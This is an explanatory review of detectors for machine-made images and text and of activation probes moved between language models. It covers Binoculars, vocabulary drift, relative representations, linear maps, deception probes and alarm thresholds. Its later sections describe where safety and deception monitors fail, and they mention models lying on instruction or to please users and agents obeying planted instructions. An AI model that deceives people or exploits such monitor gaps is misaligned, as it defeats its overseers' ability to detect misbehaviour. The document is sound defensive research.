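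Some results look much better. A detector in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), trained only on ProGAN images and their real counterparts, averaged 97.3% on an older benchmark of GANs and early diffusion models. That is impressive transfer, but Ojha's method also did fairly well on those generators, at about 81%, and still fell to chance on the current ones. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that a regularly updated system almost perfectly detected 18 of 21 generators it had not been specifically tuned for. Most of those were diffusion models or GANs, and the system may have learned from closely related generators.

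Many diffusion models share a newer trace. A latent diffusion model generates a compressed picture, which an autoencoder's decoder expands into pixels. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) links a high-frequency trace to this autoencoder and also finds it in the later models SDXL and FLUX.1. FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers at each position of the compressed picture, where Stable Diffusion stores four. In edited photographs, FLUX.1 disturbed the background less (1.63 against 2.41 on the paper's measure) and was harder to detect. This trace too may fade as autoencoders improve.

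### How Binoculars compares two language models

The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it. Machine-made text generally has lower average surprise than human text, but surprise also depends on the subject. A story about a capybara that studies astrophysics has high average surprise whether a person or a model writes it, so a detector without access to the prompt may classify a machine-written version as human.

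Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this with a second language model:

score = average surprise of the actual words / average expected surprise

To get the expected surprise at each position, they take one model's probabilities *p* and the other's probabilities *q* and compute

Σ p(word) × (−log q(word))

over every possible next word. This is how surprising the text would be to one model if the other had chosen each word. Some invented numbers show why the ratio helps:

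| Text | Actual surprise | Expected surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, ordinary subject | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Language model, ordinary subject | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Person, odd subject | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| Language model, odd subject | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The model's text on the odd subject (3.0) is more surprising than the person's text on the ordinary one (2.1), so no threshold on actual surprise separates people from models here, but the score separates them easily. With two versions of the open-weight model Falcon-7B, Hans and colleagues used a threshold of 0.901, and a real GPT-4 passage about the capybara scored 0.73.

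Binoculars relies on language models resembling one another more than they resemble people. Otherwise one model's predictions would be no guide to another's output, and text from a third model would be as hard to predict as a person's. This assumption held up well in 2024, when Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's text in three datasets while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text, without training on any ChatGPT text. It also detected about 90% of a set of GPT-4 answers. But the score measures whether a language model could plausibly have produced a text, so the US Constitution, which models have largely memorised, received 0.76, a clear "machine" score.

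Hans and colleagues suspected that the likeness came from similar transformer designs and from training on Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Later evidence points more towards post-training. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors often judged text from base models to be human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions. If those results also apply to Binoculars, similar designs and shared web text are not enough to explain the likeness.

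Testing a detector on generators related to its scoring model can inflate the results. In a test on Kazakh text, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that the detector Binoculars performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.509, when it scored text with Qwen3-4B. Scoring with a Gemma model gave an AUROC of 0.981, but two of the generators in the test were also Gemma models.

### Text detectors and new model versions

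*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. Most detectors mistook news-style summaries from some generators for human writing, though some detectors caught nearly every generator. Detectors also improved over the rounds of testing.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors on text from 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Each version rewrote about 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. They set every detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Binoculars and three other public detectors missed more than two thirds of each version's rewrites. Rewrites keep a person's content, so they may be harder to spot than text a model writes from scratch.

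Detectors trained on the rewrites did far better. They typically caught 99.9% when the training data included the version under test. When it included only earlier versions from the same company, they still caught a median of 95.4% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

Word choice largely explains the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word and found that the more two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did at catching the other (rank correlation −0.85). The two collapses came at the two largest shifts in vocabulary. Which company developed the model mattered less. A detector trained on a GPT-4o version from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, whereas one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest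 versions also failed on GPT-4, so newer training data can't replace older data.

### How long transfer lasts

A detector of machine-made images or text works on new generators only if they share whatever causes the trace it learned to detect. Neither a generator's age nor its developer reliably predicts this. A detector trained on Qwen2.5 alone caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, but one trained on GPT-4 alone caught at most 0.6% of those by any version since GPT-5. Checking the cause directly would be more informative, for example by comparing a new version's vocabulary with that of the versions in the training data, or by finding out whether a new image generator uses a familiar decoder.

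In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, training on every new version led either to many false positives or to many missed rewrites. They ran 23 detectors side by side, one per version, and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector's 1% false-positive rate added to the total. If the errors had been independent, the total would have been about 21%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them. Pangram, a commercial detector that the AI conference NeurIPS has used to screen submissions, wrongly flagged just one human abstract in 5,000 but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so a low false-positive rate is no evidence that a detector still works on the newest models.

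## Activation monitors moved from one language model to another

Bakker and Louizos (2026) say in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that some companies already use monitors that read a chatbot's activations to catch misuse. If developers could move a monitor to each new model, they would need fewer new examples of misbehaviour to train it.

### Training a probe and copying it

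Most activation monitors are linear probes. To train one, researchers run labelled examples through the model, such as safe and unsafe requests, and record the activations *h* at one layer. They then choose weights *w* and an offset *b* so that

probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the unsafe examples and low for the safe ones. With two activations, weights of (1.5, −1) and an offset of −1, an input with activations (2, 1) has a score of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a probability of 0.73.

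A probe has one weight for each activation in a layer, so a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations per layer, doesn't fit Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048. The two models also have different numbers of layers, so it isn't obvious which layers correspond. Even when the sizes match, unrelated models use different coordinates, as an earlier section explained. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 4,096 activations, so Bakker and Louizos could copy probes directly from one to the other. On trivia questions, the copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, no better than chance, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on the model they came from.

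Copying a monitor works much better between models with common ancestry. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each model and to a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Two directions 35 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the original probe still points in mostly the right direction.

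### Describing inputs by their angles

For unrelated models, one solution is to replace the models' own coordinates with similarities between inputs. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. This list of similarities, called the input's relative representation, has one number per anchor, however many activations the model has.

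In the example below, network B arranges inputs exactly as network A does, but with everything turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Activations for anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Activations for a new input | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) |
| New input's similarity to anchor 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New input's similarity to anchor 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

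A probe that reads the first activation gives 3 in network A and −8 in network B, but a probe trained on the two similarities gives the same answer in both.

This works when the networks differ by a rotation, reflection or change of scale, but not when one network adds a constant to its activations. If network B added 5 to the first activation of every input, the similarities would become −0.08 and −0.45. Subtracting the average activation before computing the similarities would fix this, and Moschella and colleagues point out that many networks already centre their activations.

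Real networks are not exact rotations of each other, so some accuracy is lost in the transfer. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on the relative representations of one text model, then tested them on those of another. When sorting questions by type, the classifiers averaged 88.1 out of 100 with the original model and 75.9 with a different one. With ordinary activations, the score fell from 91.7 to 21.5. These classifiers only had to recognise properties of the text, whereas a monitor may have to predict what the model itself will do.

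### Transfer without labels from the new model

Bakker and Louizos adapted the method to monitoring in October 2026. They join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list, so they don't have to match layers between models. They measure the angle between an input's list and each anchor's list, and train a linear probe on the angles. To move the probe to a new model, they run the same 300 or 600 anchors through that model, which requires no labels from it and no further training.

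They tested three kinds of probe:

- For trivia, the probe predicts which option is correct, just before the model answers.
- For safety, it predicts whether the model's answer is unsafe, as judged by another model, Llama Guard 3.
- For mathematics, it predicts from the first 128 fragments of a solution whether the final answer will be right.

The trivia and safety tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics test used four models, including two that were not among the six. The table gives average AUROC, and its last column gives the share of above-chance performance that remained after a monitor was moved to another model.

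| Test | Probe trained on the same model | Probe from another model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.949 | 0.811 | 69% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.875 | 0.816 | 84% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% |

For TruthfulQA, for example, the share is

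(0.725 − 0.5) / (0.891 − 0.5) = 0.58

Bakker and Louizos summarise their results as keeping at least 85% on average. They average within each kind of test and assume that the developer picks the source model whose probe works best on the other source models. This choice raises BeaverTails to 81% and Toxic-chat to 90%, which average about 85%. It raises TruthfulQA only to 59%, but the trivia average doesn't reveal this loss because the results on MMLU and SciQ are near-perfect.

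The trivia results may also be weaker evidence about knowledge than they appear. The models usually choose the correct option, so a probe can do well by detecting which option the model is about to choose. If that were all it detected, its AUROC would equal the model's accuracy, which averages 0.87 on MMLU, 0.96 on SciQ and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Probes for the model's choice do transfer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every dataset. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probes' AUROC of 0.725 is barely above the 0.69 expected from detecting the choice alone, while the same-model probes' 0.891 is well above it. The transferred probes clearly beat this baseline on MMLU, though possibly because they also detect how confident the model is. A monitor that detects only the upcoming choice is of little use, because the choice appears in the answer a moment later.

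### Failures where the information was present

Some transferred probes failed even though a probe trained on the new model worked. On TruthfulQA, probes from all five other models were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B (average AUROC 0.464), which answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. Across the trivia tests, probes transferred much better to models that answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.98), as one would expect if the probes mostly detect the model's choice. But Llama-3.2-3B accounts for only part of the loss on TruthfulQA, since the average AUROC for the other five models is still about 0.78.

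Low accuracy doesn't explain every failure. Mathematics probes from the four original models had an AUROC of 0.524 on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself. Trivia probes transferred to it with an AUROC of 0.944. Unlike the four original models, GPT-OSS-20B sends each piece of text through only some of its components, but it also differs from them in other ways, so the cause of the mathematics failure is unknown.

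Transfer can also work in only one direction. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.829, but one moved in the opposite direction had 0.429. A separate test on MMLU used Llama models of different sizes. A probe moved from a model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion reached 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one reached 0.505, although the smaller model's own probe reached 0.682.

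Nobody has found a reliable way to predict these failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos checked whether probes transferred better between models that arranged the anchors similarly. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.27, depending on how they measured transfer.

### Learning a bridge between two models

Another approach is to learn a map from one model's activations to another's. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models in a pair. They used 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, giving 110 pairs counting both directions.

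They moved two probes to a new model, one for whether a review is positive and another that picks the correct answer to a question. They compared the second with the new model's own probe, measuring what share of that probe's improvement the transferred one achieved. If the new model scores 50% without a probe, 80% with its own and 71% with the transferred one, the transferred probe gains 21 points out of a possible 30, or 70% of the improvement. The results depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map.

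| Prompts used to fit the map | Accuracy on reviews | Improvement kept on ARC (science questions) | Improvement kept on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 81.7% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those the probe reads | 89.6% | 88% | 98% |
| Mathematics problems only | 57.5% | −66% | 15% |

The new models' own review probes averaged 89.5%, so transferring a probe with the best map lost no accuracy on reviews. The −66% means the transferred probe picked worse answers than the model did without a probe.

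The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, yet the first map transferred the ARC probe badly. The reason is that this probe reads a question followed by a possible answer, and those prompts contained only questions. A map can't learn how two models correspond in a direction along which its training prompts never vary. Armstrong and colleagues' fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights. If the prompts' total squared variation along one axis is *s* and the penalty is λ, the map preserves this fraction of a probe's direction along that axis:

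s / (s + λ)

With a penalty of 1, a variation of 19 preserves 95% of the direction, a variation of 0.25 preserves 20%, and a variation of 0 preserves none of it. Armstrong and colleagues combined these fractions into a coverage score, which requires no labels from the new model. Transfer tended to be better when coverage was higher, with rank correlations of 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for reviews. The score can serve as a warning that the prompts are unsuitable, but it isn't designed for identifying which pairs of models correspond well when the set of prompts is fixed.

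Anchors seem to need to cover prompts similar to those the probe is tested on. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the safety dataset, probes moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat reached only 0.651, compared with 0.796 in the other direction. The Toxic-chat prompts were further from the BeaverTails anchors than the BeaverTails prompts were from the Toxic-chat anchors.

Smaller studies also found that how well a probe transfers depends on what it detects. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used 2,000 unlabelled examples to move a sentiment probe from the smallest Pythia model to one about six times as large. The moved probe reached an AUROC of 0.875, almost the same as the 0.885 of the larger model's own probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two Pythia models. Most worked reasonably well, but those for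 programming languages and human languages needed retraining.

Two earlier methods need more data. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred changes to activations between models, rather than probes, and learned a separate mapping for each pair of models from each task's data. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) describes ACT-ViT, which detects false statements by treating a model's activations as an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Each language model has its own linear adapter, which feeds a shared detector. Frasca's post *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out* reports tests on three language models.

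| Method | Data from the source model or models | Data from the new model | Training for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos | Labelled examples | Unlabelled anchors | None |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Labelled examples | Unlabelled prompts like those the probe reads | A linear map for each pair |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Data for the task | Data for the task | A bridge for each pair |
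| ACT-ViT | Labelled examples from several models | Activations from the new model | An adapter for each model |
| New probe | None | Labelled examples | The probe itself |

Transfer may save less work than this comparison suggests. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their transferred ARC probe was worth about 25 labelled questions on the new model. A new probe trained on 200 labelled questions did better than the transferred one. Transfer saves more work when examples of the behaviour are rare, as they are for serious misbehaviour.

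### Whether activations add anything to the text

A text monitor avoids the problem of transfer, so activations are worth using only if they improve detection or reduce the computation it requires. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. A text monitor with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could therefore reproduce them. Real text monitors are more limited, and a probe adds little computation because it reuses calculations the model has already done.

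Gao compared text monitors, probes and combinations of the two on four tasks. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of cases detected at a threshold that allows at most 5% false alarms.

| Task | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes requests | 0.940, 38% | 0.945, 50% | 0.957, 64% |
| Predict that a model will refuse | 0.899, 61% | 0.934, 72% | 0.935, 72% |
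| Predict that an agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker | 0.786, 5% | 0.803, 5% | 0.799, 3% |
| Predict that a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 0.850, no threshold | 0.874, no threshold | 0.871, no threshold |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. On the first, the text monitor used only patterns of words, so a better text monitor might have done as well. For refusals and planted instructions, the text monitor also used predictions from a larger language model. Activations made no reliable difference on either agent task, and no monitor detected more than 5% of the planted instructions. A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on planted instructions across individual attempts, but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

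Tsatsos found a larger advantage of 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC for his probes over a text classifier on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words. He notes that the advantage depends on the test set, and XSTest seems especially hard for a classifier that relies on wording.

Neither study compared a text monitor with a probe moved between unrelated models. The safety tests by Bakker and Louizos can't show which is more accurate, because their labels came from Llama Guard 3, a text monitor that reads only the request and the answer. Llama Guard 3 would score perfectly on these tests by definition, so a transferred probe might use less compute but couldn't score higher.

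### Deception probes

Monitoring activations should help most when the text looks innocent, as when a model lies about something it knows. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) is the most direct test of moving a deception probe between model families. Nyoma trained a probe on one family's relative representations and applied it to two others, with a mean AUROC of 0.933. When he also changed how he got the models to lie, the mean fell to 0.821.

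These figures probably overstate how well the probe detects deception. In Nyoma's main set-up, the models lied because a prompt told them to play a fiction game, and they gave honest answers to short, direct questions. A probe or a text monitor could separate the two by recognising the game. The lower figure is better evidence because the format changed, but in both formats the models still lied after a special instruction. The experiments also used at most a few dozen simple facts per model.

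This problem affects much of the research on deception probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the standard training data as the same statement produced twice, once when the model is told to be honest and once when it is told to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns that such instructions may change the style of the text as well as its honesty. In one of its datasets, 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie.

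Probes can fail on a new kind of deception even when the model stays the same. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that existing probes missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to rank them the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception, and only half of them ranked among the three best probes for their own type. Most of those results come from one model, Gemma 2 9B, and the paper does not test transfer to other designs or to agents.

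### Checks before trusting a transferred monitor

A developer has to reset the monitor's alarm threshold on the new model, because the old threshold can stop working even if AUROC stays the same. AUROC can also understate how much worse the monitor gets at catching unsafe answers. When Bakker and Louizos allowed 10% false alarms on BeaverTails, same-model probes caught 82.0% of unsafe answers and transferred probes caught 55.4%. On Toxic-chat the figures were 65.9% and 47.7%. They used the test labels to find the threshold that gave exactly 10% false alarms, which a developer without labels couldn't do.

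Setting a threshold requires only harmless cases, which are usually easy to collect. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 of them to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. If 5% of harmless cases score above some level, the chance that *m* independent cases all score below it is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% when *m* is 59. Gao had only 23 harmless cases for the web-browsing agent and so set no threshold. Even a properly set threshold can fail on different tasks. In tests on planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks, even though the model stayed the same.

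False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A monitor's success on several model families is weak evidence that it will work on another. On Toxic-chat, the safety probes by Bakker and Louizos reached an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, but only 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. The GPT-OSS-20B result is less of a failure than it appears, because a probe trained on that model itself reached only 0.731. A developer needs that comparison, or at least labelled test cases, to tell whether the transfer failed or the property is hard to detect in the new model.

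Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on a few hundred examples that included refusals. Ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, while probes that used anchors and several layers together lost at most 0.04. The ordinary probes' losses contrast with the small changes that Tsatsos found, so a developer can't assume that a probe will still work well on an updated model just because it was derived from the old one, and needs to test the probe again.

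A monitor is hardest to test on a behaviour that the source model never showed, and the new model may rarely show it in tests either. On BeaverTails, only 1.0% of OLMo-3-7B's answers were unsafe, and one of its three test sets contained no unsafe answers. A developer can use such a set to measure false alarms, but not how much misbehaviour the monitor would catch.

Researchers can get more cases by training or instructing models to misbehave. *The Geometry of Lies* uses a public competition, Aletheia's Quest, that tests lie detectors on such models. The competition has separate tracks for monitors that use only text and monitors that use activations, which should make the two easier to compare. But it ranks entries by average AUROC, so a winner could still give too many false alarms at any threshold a company would use.
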